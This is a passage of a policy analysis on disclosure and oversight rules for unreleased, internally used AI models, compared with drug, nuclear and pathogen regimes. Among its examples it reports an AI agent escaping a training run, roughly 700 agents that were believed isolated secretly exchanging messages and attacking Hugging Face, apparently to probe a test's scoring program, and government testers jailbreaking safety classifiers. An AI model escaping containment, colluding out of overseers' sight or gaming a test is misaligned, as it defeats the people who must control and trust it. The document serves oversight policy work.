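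Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The rules for the most dangerous experiments of this kind have changed repeatedly. A stricter federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to have it revised or replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The government missed the September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

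The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. It bans federal funding for gain-of-function research that could have serious consequences for society. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a judgement about what the research might lead to. The policy names seven such outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one.

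The duty starts before the experiment, when a scientist applies for money:

1. The scientist states in writing whether the work could produce one of the seven outcomes.
2. If it might, at least five experts at the institution, none with a conflict of interest, help to weigh the risks against the benefits.
3. A single independent body then reviews the proposal, if possible within 90 days, and advises the funding agency whether the work is permissible.
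4. If the work later seems to fall under the ban, the scientist stops at once and informs the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

Most of this depends on the first step, in which scientists judge their own proposals. The independent body may therefore audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and this applies to failing to recognise dangerous results as well as failing to report them. Both measures would suit AI, because in most proposals for reporting on internal models, the company decides whether a change is significant. A regulator could check a random sample of the changes the company judged too small to report, and penalise it for careless misjudgements.

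The independent body must publish its members' names and a yearly account of its recommendations, leaving out commercial secrets and details that could endanger security. Institutions that receive federal money must also report dangerous research they do with non-federal money, but only once a year.

Private research is the largest gap. An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though a refusal may count against it if it applies for funding later. According to the policy, a full ban would need new legislation. An equivalent rule for AI would miss nearly every leading laboratory, because investors and customers fund them. The policy also mostly exempts research done only on computers, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents. The White House will set up a group to monitor work that combines biology with AI.

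In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts who oppose the ban say it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. AI companies face a similar problem, since they have to let a model attempt dangerous tasks to find out whether defenders should prepare for them. Requiring companies to disclose such tests would harm preparedness less than banning them.

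The system was not yet complete in autumn 2026. The independent body was due by 18 October and guidance for institutions by 17 November, and institutions had until 16 January 2027 to appoint their own reviewers. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps already paused research on hold until NIH issues its own requirements. This history is a warning about response time for a resilience policy, because a government with half a century of experience in biosafety took over a year to write one replacement policy and longer to put it into practice.

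### The three regimes beside AI

| | Drugs | Nuclear power | Pathogens | AI, under US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | First dose in a person | Construction, then operation | Possession of a listed agent, or a funding proposal | A very large training run, then risk assessments and incidents |
| Who is told | The FDA and doctors in the trial | The NRC and, through peer review, other operators | Federal agencies and institutional reviewers | State offices |
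| What stays confidential | Usually the whole application | Security details and peer reviews | Laboratories' identities and security, trade secrets | Summaries of risk from internal use |
| Fastest deadline | 7 days | 1 hour | Immediately | 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (California) |
| Main weakness so far | Late or missing results, with no fines by 2020 | Inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse | Private research largely outside the policy on experiments | Companies decide much of what counts |

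AI companies already have some duties of each kind, so their rules differ mainly in timing and in who checks. In the other industries, officials can refuse permission before the dangerous act, or at least withhold funding for it. The state AI laws don't require a company to get anyone's approval for a model it keeps in-house.

### How far the analogies hold

Stix and colleagues treat pathogens, chemicals and pesticides as the closest comparisons to AI, because accidents with them can spread fast and far and are hard to reverse. They moved reactors and aircraft to an appendix, since accidents there are usually more local. This ranking makes sense for the size of the danger, but nuclear power is at least as useful for studying how outsiders find out, because it has the fastest reports and the only inspectors who work on site every day.

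All three regimes benefit from a physical act that other people can witness, such as a nurse giving an injection, a builder pouring concrete or a supplier shipping a vial. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips, but someone standing in the data centre cannot see whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers. Engineers can also copy a model in minutes or give it new tools without leaving any sign outside the company.

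The older industries agree fairly well on what counts as harm. Doctors can recognise liver failure, and instruments can measure a dose of radiation. AI companies still disagree about when an agent has deceived someone or escaped control. The drug rules suggest a way round this, because they have doctors record events before arguing about causes. A developer could log every time an agent acted outside its permissions, whether staff took it for misalignment, a bug or part of a test, and show the log to a regulator. Such a log would have included the alert that OpenAI's staff misread. It would also contain many trivial entries, as the pathogen reports do.

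Regulators of reactors and drugs can also draw on decades of incidents, while the dated record for unreleased models covers little more than a year. That short record doesn't necessarily make detailed rules for AI premature. The NIH's first guidelines on genetic engineering were strict, though it issued them in 1976, when the technique was a few years old and nobody had recorded an injury from it. The NIH relaxed them over the following years as the early reviews and reports helped to show that experiments were safer than scientists had feared. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want from evidence-seeking policies, except that the NIH also imposed restrictions at the start.

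A more serious objection to copying these regimes is that they may be too slow for AI. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% during a 30-day wait and by about 68% during a 90-day review. Even the pathogen policy's expedited review can take 30 days. An AI regulator would have to decide in days or let companies proceed during the review.

### What the starting act would be for a model

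A law on unreleased models could tie the duty to disclose to a training run, a test result or the first internal use. Suppose a company trains a model from 1 October to 20 December. Its staff start using the model for research on 1 February, and a test in mid-February shows that it is unusually good at hacking.

| Starting act | When the authority hears | What it can learn at that point |
|---|---|---|
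| Training run | By 1 October | The size of the run and the planned security |
| First internal use, after a 30-day wait | By 2 January | Test results for the finished model, if the law requires them |
| Alarming test result | Mid-February | The hacking ability, two weeks after staff began to use the model |

#### A training run

Like a construction permit, this trigger gives the earliest notice. The amount of computing used is also easier to measure than the danger a model poses. A duty that begins with training would cover accidents before anyone uses the model for work, such as the escape of an OpenAI agent from a training run in September 2026.

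But a reactor's design predicts fairly well what it will do, whereas nobody can predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. The computing needed for a given ability also falls every year, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. A company can also make an existing model more capable without further training, by letting it use more tokens on each task.

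#### A test result

A disclosure duty triggered by a test result tracks the danger most closely, and it would spare companies with harmless models the paperwork. It resembles the pathogen policy, which is based on what an experiment could produce. Under that policy, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". AI law could set a similarly low bar for uncertain test scores.

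A company can avoid the duty by not running the test, or by running it late or badly. In the example, staff had used the model for two weeks before anyone checked its hacking ability. A law could set the dates and methods of the tests and allow random audits of reassuring results. Some earlier event would then have to trigger the testing, so the law would no longer depend on the test result alone.

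#### First internal use

Stix and colleagues want the main checks to come before a company's own staff use a model. The company would test the model, and an independent board would decide whether staff may use it and on what terms. The board would write rules about who has access and for what purpose, and the company would share its test results with selected officials. One precedent they draw on is the test marketing of a new chemical, whose manufacturer must state in advance the maximum quantity, the maximum number of people exposed and the length of the trial. An AI company could likewise state how many employees would use the model, how much computing power they would use, and for how long.

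They ask the companies to do all this and leave government intervention for later. Their proposal therefore copies the timing of disclosure in licensed industries but doesn't include a regulator with the power to refuse approval. A board that the company appoints might be less willing to delay a valuable model than the FDA is to delay a drug.

First internal use is the best single choice, because it comes after test results are available but before the model does most of its work. It also corresponds to the first human dose in a drug trial. But "use" is hard to define. The damage at Hugging Face came from a test, and OpenAI believed that the agents in it could not reach the outside world. If the duty began only when a company knowingly let a model affect real systems, OpenAI would have had no duty before the attack, just as Dugway's staff thought they had none for spores they believed were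 dead.

Drug law avoids this problem by tying disclosure to the first test on a person. AI law could tie it to the first time a model runs code or uses other tools, including in training and evaluation, however well contained the company believes the model is. Since developers now give models tools during training, this may happen before the model is finished, in which case the first filing would contain few final results.

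A two-stage procedure like nuclear power's could deal with that. When it began a large training run, the company would send a short notice with its security plan and the limits on what the model could reach. It would have to send a full file with test results before staff used the model for ordinary work, and an update within days of an alarming test result or a large increase in computing or permissions. In the example, the authority would hear of the model on 1 October and of its hacking ability by 2 January, provided the full file had to include a hacking test. Under the current state laws, the first summary would arrive on 31 March.

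AI companies produce many versions of each model, and a full filing for every one would overwhelm both the companies and the regulator. Drug sponsors solve a similar problem by amending a single application, which can cover several trials of the same drug. An AI company could likewise file once for a family of models and then report changes. It would have an incentive to present a new model as a small variation on an old one, and a regulator would probably learn more from random checks of the amendments than from a second long filing.

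## Trade secrets, security and racing as reasons not to disclose

When a developer sends an authority the details of an unreleased model, those details could reach a competitor, help a thief, or push a rival to move faster with fewer precautions. Charnock and colleagues discuss all three dangers. They deserve more attention than a company's fear of embarrassment, because a badly designed disclosure rule could reduce investment in research or make an accident more likely.

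### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage because competitors don't have it. An AI company's trade secrets include its training code, its methods for preparing data and the results of its failed experiments. Publishing a test score reveals much less, since competitors learn what a model can do but not how to build one.

Even a score can help a competitor by showing that a goal is achievable. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it kept the details of its training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. It is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement helped, because DeepSeek may already have been close, and OpenAI suspected it of training on answers from OpenAI's models. Competitors cannot collect answers from an unreleased model, so a report about one probably gives away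 less than a launch.

Other parts of a report could reveal more to rivals, such as a new training run or a use for AI they had not considered. But companies already publish some of this when it suits them. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has described using Codex, its programming agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. A similarly general statement to a regulator would do OpenAI little commercial harm.

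#### What the Monsanto case protects

The main US precedent is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the government to register its pesticides. A federal law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use such data to evaluate competitors' applications and disclose much of it to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

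The US Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Whether disclosure is a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Trade secrets would stay confidential | Possibly, if Monsanto had marked the data as secret and received too little compensation |
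| From 1 October 1978 | Qualified members of the public could see safety data | No |

A legislature is therefore in a much better position if it announces its disclosure rules in advance than if it promises secrecy and later breaks that promise. California has promised to keep developers' summaries of internal use confidential, so it may have to pay compensation if it later publishes any that contain trade secrets.

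The Court's reasoning fits unreleased models less well than pesticides. The Court held that a voluntary submission of data in exchange for the economic advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking". A company that keeps its model in-house does not need permission to sell it, so it gets no such advantage in return for its data. Later courts have also read the case narrowly. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which the state could publish. An AI law would probably be safer in court if it kept methods confidential and required publication only of facts about danger.

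A current lawsuit tests how much a state can make AI companies publish. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to LawAI, it also claims that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. A confidential disclosure requirement would probably raise fewer of these objections than a public one.

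On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the California law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the dispute then moved to a federal appeals court. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, which suggests that at least two of xAI's competitors can tolerate a general description. The law does not apply to unreleased models.

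#### Public records and redaction

A company might fear that competitors could get its confidential report by requesting it from the government. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, when a company was required to submit information, many courts applied this exemption only if release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now qualifies at least when the company customarily keeps it private and the government has assured the company that it will also keep it private.

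A developer that guards its test scores could therefore probably keep them from the public even if releasing them would do it little commercial harm. A separate statute makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so competitors are unlikely to get a confidential report through a records request. The greater danger is that the exemption also hides facts that defenders need.

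Redaction can have the same effect on a published report. Suppose a company writes in a draft that since 1 February, 300 researchers have used a model that broke into 42 of 60 test networks, compared with 15 for the company's best product. The lawyers delete the date and the number of researchers because they reveal the research schedule, and the scores because they might interest attackers. Readers of the published version learn only that researchers use a model that is better than the company's products at some security tasks. The redaction clauses in the AI statutes could plausibly justify each deletion, but a water company could not tell from the remaining text whether to bring forward its repairs.

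The pesticide law deals with this by separating safety data from manufacturing methods. Since 1978 qualified requesters have been able to see health, safety and environmental data even when it reveals trade secrets. Manufacturing and quality control processes stay confidential unless the EPA finds that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. The EPA also needs the submitter's consent to give the data to a foreign or multinational pesticide company. An AI law could similarly list facts that a developer may not redact, such as the date of first use and the results of dangerous-capability tests, while protecting training code.

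#### Who benefits from secrecy

Critics of secrecy think it mainly serves the companies. The METR employee who favours total research transparency complains in the post on Planned Obsolescence that companies could redact whatever they had told METR. During one exercise, only one METR employee was allowed to know the findings, and for three weeks he had to hide them from his own manager in meetings. When METR could discuss its wider risk report with more people, they raised many considerations the small group had missed.

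Secrecy can therefore make a safety assessment worse as well as hide it from the public. The companies still have a legitimate interest in protecting their methods, but that does not justify withholding a fact merely because it would make them look careless.

### Security

A thief might learn from a report which company has a model worth stealing, who can use it and how the company guards it. An attacker without access to the model might learn which kinds of systems have weaknesses that AI can now find, and could then look for the same weaknesses with a cheaper model.

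Charnock and colleagues' concern about detailed accounts of monitoring does not apply to alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves. A company can usually publish the principles it trains a model to follow without exposing a weakness. They base their concern on how safeguards work rather than on recorded thefts that followed disclosures, so there is little evidence of how often such harm would occur.

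Secrecy is a poor defence against the most capable spies. A foreign intelligence service can often tell which companies lead from their hiring, chip purchases and products. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, was kept secret from the American public and most of Congress, but not from Soviet spies. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that what they learned sped up the Soviet programme by a year or two. If a hostile government already has a source inside an AI laboratory, secrecy leaves defenders uninformed without keeping the information from that government.

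Disclosure to trusted outsiders has also improved security. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests and answers. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers got past the safeguards by several methods, including coded requests and universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. The companies used these findings to strengthen their defences.

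Defenders and criminals mostly need different facts:

| Fact in the report | Value to defenders | Value to a thief or attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of systems the model can attack | High, for deciding what to protect first | Some, as a hint about where to look |
| A specific flaw the model has found | High for whoever can repair it, low for others | High until users install the repair |
| Where the company stores the weights, and who can reach them | Almost none | High |
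| How the company monitors its staff and models | High for expert testers, low for others | High |

Only the general description of the danger has to reach many defenders, and it is less useful to a criminal than the other facts. Software researchers already handle specific flaws separately, normally telling the software's maker in private and publishing the details later. Google's Project Zero, for example, usually gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. An AI developer could send each flaw to the company that can fix it, warn hospitals and utilities about the general capability, and tell neither group how it protects the weights.

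Even a general warning about a capability gives attackers some help, but they will eventually learn of the capability anyway, from a launch or a rival's model. If defenders hear nothing until then, they get no head start. A government office that collected reports from every leading company would also be a tempting target. To limit the damage from a break-in, it should not hold model weights, training code or complete descriptions of safeguards.

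### Race signalling

Race signalling is the effect of a disclosed capability on rivals, who may respond by working faster or cutting safeguards. Charnock and colleagues' main example is news that a company has suddenly moved computing power to internal research.

Some evidence suggests that companies react to such news. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring some releases forward. He did not say it would shorten its safety tests, and R1 was a public product, not a model described in a report. The case for an effect on safety depends largely on theory.

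#### A two-team race

The best-known theory comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is

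c − s.

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 2, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

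Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose at first that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the wins it would have had anyway become riskier, which costs it x/2. The gain and the cost balance when

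s = µ / 2e.

Here s is 1, so both teams are completely safe.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best choice is s = c/2. A weak team takes more risk because it will probably lose otherwise. The chance of disaster, averaged over all possible pairs of teams, is one in three.

Finally, suppose both teams' capabilities are public, at 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team gains nothing from its rival's success, so it drops all precautions and scores 1.2. The leader can keep a safety level of only 0.3 and stay ahead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be completely safe. Averaged over all pairs of capabilities, the risk is five in twelve, or about 42%, so public knowledge has made the race more dangerous.

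The result depends on the settings, as other values in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% | 67% |

AI companies test their own models, so they cannot return to the ignorance in the top row. A public capability report moves their rivals from the middle row towards the bottom one. This adds about 8 percentage points of risk in the first case but removes 14 in the second, where the teams are less hostile. With five teams, the race is much more dangerous, but publication makes almost no difference at these settings. If µ is 5 instead of 2, publication raises the risk with five teams from 17% to 39%.

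Learning a rival's capability can lead a developer to choose more safety or less, depending on whether its lead turns out to be wide or narrow. With e = 1 and µ = 2, a leader with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it learns that the rival is at 0.9, it cuts its safety to 0.1. A leader with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9 without that knowledge, but it can be completely safe if it learns that its rival is at 0.4.

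#### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. In their version, which describes two states racing to build a military technology, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. The older model is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

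If luck largely decides the race, neither side gains much by cutting corners. In one example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect disclosure to help early in research or in a new field, and to become riskier when the race is nearly over or the technology is well understood.

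They illustrate the argument with four cases. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States did not know the real number and thought it was far behind, so it rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information about a wide gap might have prevented this race. By contrast, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and do not try to catch up.

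The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had a different effect, because the Soviet Union and the United States were closely matched. President Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme a higher priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa avoided such a reaction by building six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990. These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and many other things affected each decision.

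It is unclear which case AI resembles. A former governor of India's central bank argues in Mint that rivals would probably catch up within a month or two with a laboratory that built a self-improving AI system, which would make a small lead less valuable. But he also says that many in the industry believe the first laboratory to build such a system will pull permanently ahead, and that the companies' leaders don't trust one another with so much power. In the model, teams act on their beliefs, so companies that wrongly expect a decisive win could still cut corners.

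Revealing a wide gap can also increase risk rather than reduce it if the competitors are hostile. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2021), a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. News that a company is far ahead might therefore make a commercial competitor less likely to take risks but a rival government more likely to.

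Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either side can cause a disaster, not only the winner. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions while the other side may cause the disaster anyway. This raises the risk regardless of what the two sides know about each other. This version fits internal deployment better than a race in which only the winner is dangerous, since several companies use powerful models in-house and any of them could cause an accident, a problem that keeping capabilities secret would not solve.

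#### Voluntary boasts

AI companies already publicize results that could encourage rivals to race, because impressive results attract investors, customers and staff. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which claimed to settle 377 open questions in mathematics, advertised the ability of a model that nobody outside the company could use. Anthropic published detailed test scores for Mythos Preview, including its jump in hacking ability, before any general release. A company that announces such results can't convincingly object that a report to a regulator would start a race.

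A mandatory report mainly adds what companies prefer to leave out, such as failures, weak safeguards and how much computing power they give to internal research. Only the last is clearly a race signal. Voluntary announcements may be more dangerous, because companies choose their best results and have a reason to exaggerate. Rivals who believe them may think they are further behind than they are, as the Americans did in the 1950s. A reliable report could correct that impression, but it could also reveal that two companies are almost level.

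### Forms of disclosure that do less damage

A law can require disclosure that falls short of full publication. Suppose the company whose model broke into 42 of 60 test networks reports the result on 1 March.

| Form of disclosure | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| Full publication | On 1 March, the scores of the internal model and the best product |
| Report to the government only | Nothing, unless officials issue a warning |
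| Publication after 90 days | The same scores, on 30 May |
| Aggregate for the industry | That internal models break into about twice as many networks as the products on sale |
| Range | That the model breaks into between half and three quarters of the test networks |
| Safety facts only | That the model has no internet access and outsiders test its monitoring |

#### Reports to the government only

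Confidential reports protect trade secrets well and keep security details out of public view. When a company cannot safely summarise computing figures, Charnock and colleagues suggest sharing them with trusted outsiders under non-disclosure agreements. The FDA keeps new drug applications secret for similar reasons.

Under confidential reporting, the public cannot check the company's claims or see whether officials act on them. Independent researchers cannot correct mistakes, and private companies that need to prepare depend on officials to warn them. Confidential reporting also does not stop races between states. A government that learns from the reports that its companies have only a narrow lead over foreign ones might press them to go faster.

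#### Delayed or aggregated publication

Charnock and colleagues would let a developer tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its other models, and tell the public after a short delay. The delay suits information that quickly loses its commercial value. If rivals catch up within a month or two, a company gives away little by describing its old research strategy after that.

Open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier, so a 90-day delay in disclosure could use up most of the time the public has to prepare before attackers can download a model with the same capability. Developers therefore need to disclose dangerous capabilities much sooner than research plans, or immediately warn the organisations at risk in private.

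Aggregate figures don't show which company reported what. Suppose five companies report how much of their computing for running models goes to internal use. Four report 10% and the fifth 80%, so the published average is 24%. The public would not learn that one company was using most of this computing internally, which an early warning of automated research should reveal. Publishing the highest figure without the company's name would preserve the warning, but competitors might guess whose it was.

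Aggregates also protect secrets poorly when there are few companies. If three companies average 40% and one knows its own figure is 30%, it can work out that the other two average 45%.

#### Ranges instead of scores

Reporting a range gives defenders a rough idea of the danger without showing competitors exactly who is ahead. It can also be more honest than reporting a precise number. For example, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was so uncertain that reporting only a broad range would have left out little reliable information.

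With only ranges, the public would notice gradual progress later. In the example, the model's success rate could rise from 51% to 74% without leaving its range. Companies could also time their tests or choose their methods to stay below a boundary. A regulator with the exact scores could notice both, which is a reason to use ranges only in the public version.

Wide ranges are less likely than narrow ones to encourage racing. If two companies learn that they are in the same narrow range, each knows that the other is close, which is the dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A wide range leaves them less certain of how close they are.

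#### Safety facts without methods

A company could publish which uses it forbids, whether outsiders have tested its safeguards and what incidents have occurred, without describing how it trains its models. These facts give competitors little technical help and could make cooperation easier. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would in a race, but warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust such an agreement needs.

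If the laggard gives up one kind of technology, the leader could share other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses such a pact and finds that, under some conditions, both sides keep to it because it benefits them. The leader would have to disclose more than safety facts, but it could choose discoveries that do not add to the danger.

Without any information about capabilities, the public can't judge whether the precautions are sufficient. A weekly review of the logs may be adequate for a model that writes simple code, but not for one that can break into most test networks. A safety report should therefore include at least a range for each dangerous capability.

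Companies and officials will sometimes disagree about whether a fact concerns safety or method. The number of hours a model can work unsupervised, for instance, reveals something about both. An AI law could let the regulator release a protected detail when that is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk, as the pesticide law lets the EPA do. If the law stated this power from the start, a company would know the conditions before it filed. Monsanto lost its case over the data it submitted after 1978 because it had known the conditions when it submitted them.

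## Checking developers' claims about unreleased models

Confidential reports protect a developer's secrets, but they also mean that few people can notice a mistake. Customers can compare a company's claims about a product with what the product does, but an authority checking a report on an unreleased model usually has to rely on evidence that the developer controls.

### Reasons to overstate and understate

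A developer may exaggerate what an unreleased model can do because investors pay for expected progress and cannot try the model themselves. A developer may also understate what the model can do because dangerous capabilities would give it duties under the law and its own safety framework, or because it wants to avoid alarming the public.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress would attract buyers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also asking the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supported his case. But its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has thresholds for how much AI speeds up research, so a high figure could oblige the company to do more. An outsider therefore can't tell from motives alone whether a claim is more likely to be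 too high or too low. A company can also be honestly mistaken, as OpenAI's staff reportedly were about the alert before the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders have five main ways to check:

| Means | Access needed | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | The model, with enough computing | That the model can do a certain task | Testers get a weaker version or too little computing |
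| Audits of records | Logs, test results, lists of projects | Whether a report matches the documents behind it | The developer selects the documents or never writes them |
| Indirect measures | Figures on computing, code and staff time | That research has probably sped up | Other causes can produce the same figures |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, staff and records over a long period | How the evidence fits together | The developer withholds data or limits publication |
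| Whistleblowers | None from the developer | That a report left something out | Staff fear for their jobs or know only part of the story |

### Tests by outsiders

A developer can let outsiders test a model before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has that ability, but a failure is less conclusive, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, too few attempts or too little computing power. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, completed much longer tasks when it could use more tokens. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as members of the public do. Even a much smaller difference would make an outside test a poor guide to what the company can achieve.

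Testers also need the version that staff use, with the same tools and without any safeguards that staff have switched off. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary work.

Tests cannot settle every claim a developer makes about a model. When Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, the company said that AI help with its research was not the cause. Even months of testing the model might not have shown whether this was true. Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people who made the underlying advances confirmed that the models of the time had given them little help. The company acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive, and it gave outside reviewers more information.

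### Audits of records

An auditor checks a company's report against the records behind it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

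The review found weaknesses in the report's argument, which a reviewer can do without seeing all the evidence behind it. But Anthropic's report also relied on unpublished tests and internal monitoring. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

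An audit can also reconstruct an incident. On 26 August 2026 METR published a brief investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had believed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

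Hugging Face would have found it very hard to reach this explanation, because it could see only the intrusion. But METR investigated after Hugging Face had raised the alarm. The same method would not have found an incident that everyone had missed, unless someone had searched the records without knowing what to look for.

#### How many projects to inspect

An auditor who has no particular suspicion can inspect a random sample. Suppose a share p of a company's internal projects shows a capability that the company has not disclosed, and the auditor inspects n projects. Each project has a probability of 1 − p of not showing the capability, so the auditor finds at least one that does with probability

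1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2% and the auditor inspects 50 projects, the chance of finding anything is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The auditor would find nothing in more than a third of such audits, so a clean result would be weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

| Share of projects with the capability | Chance of finding it in 50 projects | Chance of finding it in 150 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% |
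| 2% | 64% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99% |

The formula assumes that the auditor always recognises the capability when they see it. If the auditor misses it half the time, the 64% falls to about 40%.

It also assumes that every project has the same chance of selection, which isn't true if the developer chooses the sample. Say the developer has 1,000 projects, of which 20 show the capability. If it picks only from the other 980, the auditor has no chance of finding the capability, whether the sample contains 50 projects or 500. This can happen even if the developer is honest. A helpful manager may offer finished, well-documented projects, while the new capability appears in an experiment that began last week.

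Even if the auditor draws the sample, the developer can influence the result by changing the list of projects. It might leave out a secret project or split each of the 980 harmless projects in two. After such a split, the 20 revealing projects would make up 1% of the list, and the chance of finding one in a sample of 50 would again fall to about 40%.

It is safer to draw the sample from records that the company itself needs, such as the log of which chips are assigned to which jobs. A company could tamper with this log too, but its engineers rely on it every day. The auditor should finalize the list of jobs before choosing from it, and could give jobs that use more computing a higher chance of selection. A large unannounced training run would then be more likely to enter the sample than a student's small experiment. Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, could use this method.

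### Indirect measures

If AI is speeding up a company's research, its staff should be producing more, and the company should be devoting more computing to AI agents. An outsider can study figures on both without seeing the company's research ideas, but the figures are hard to interpret.

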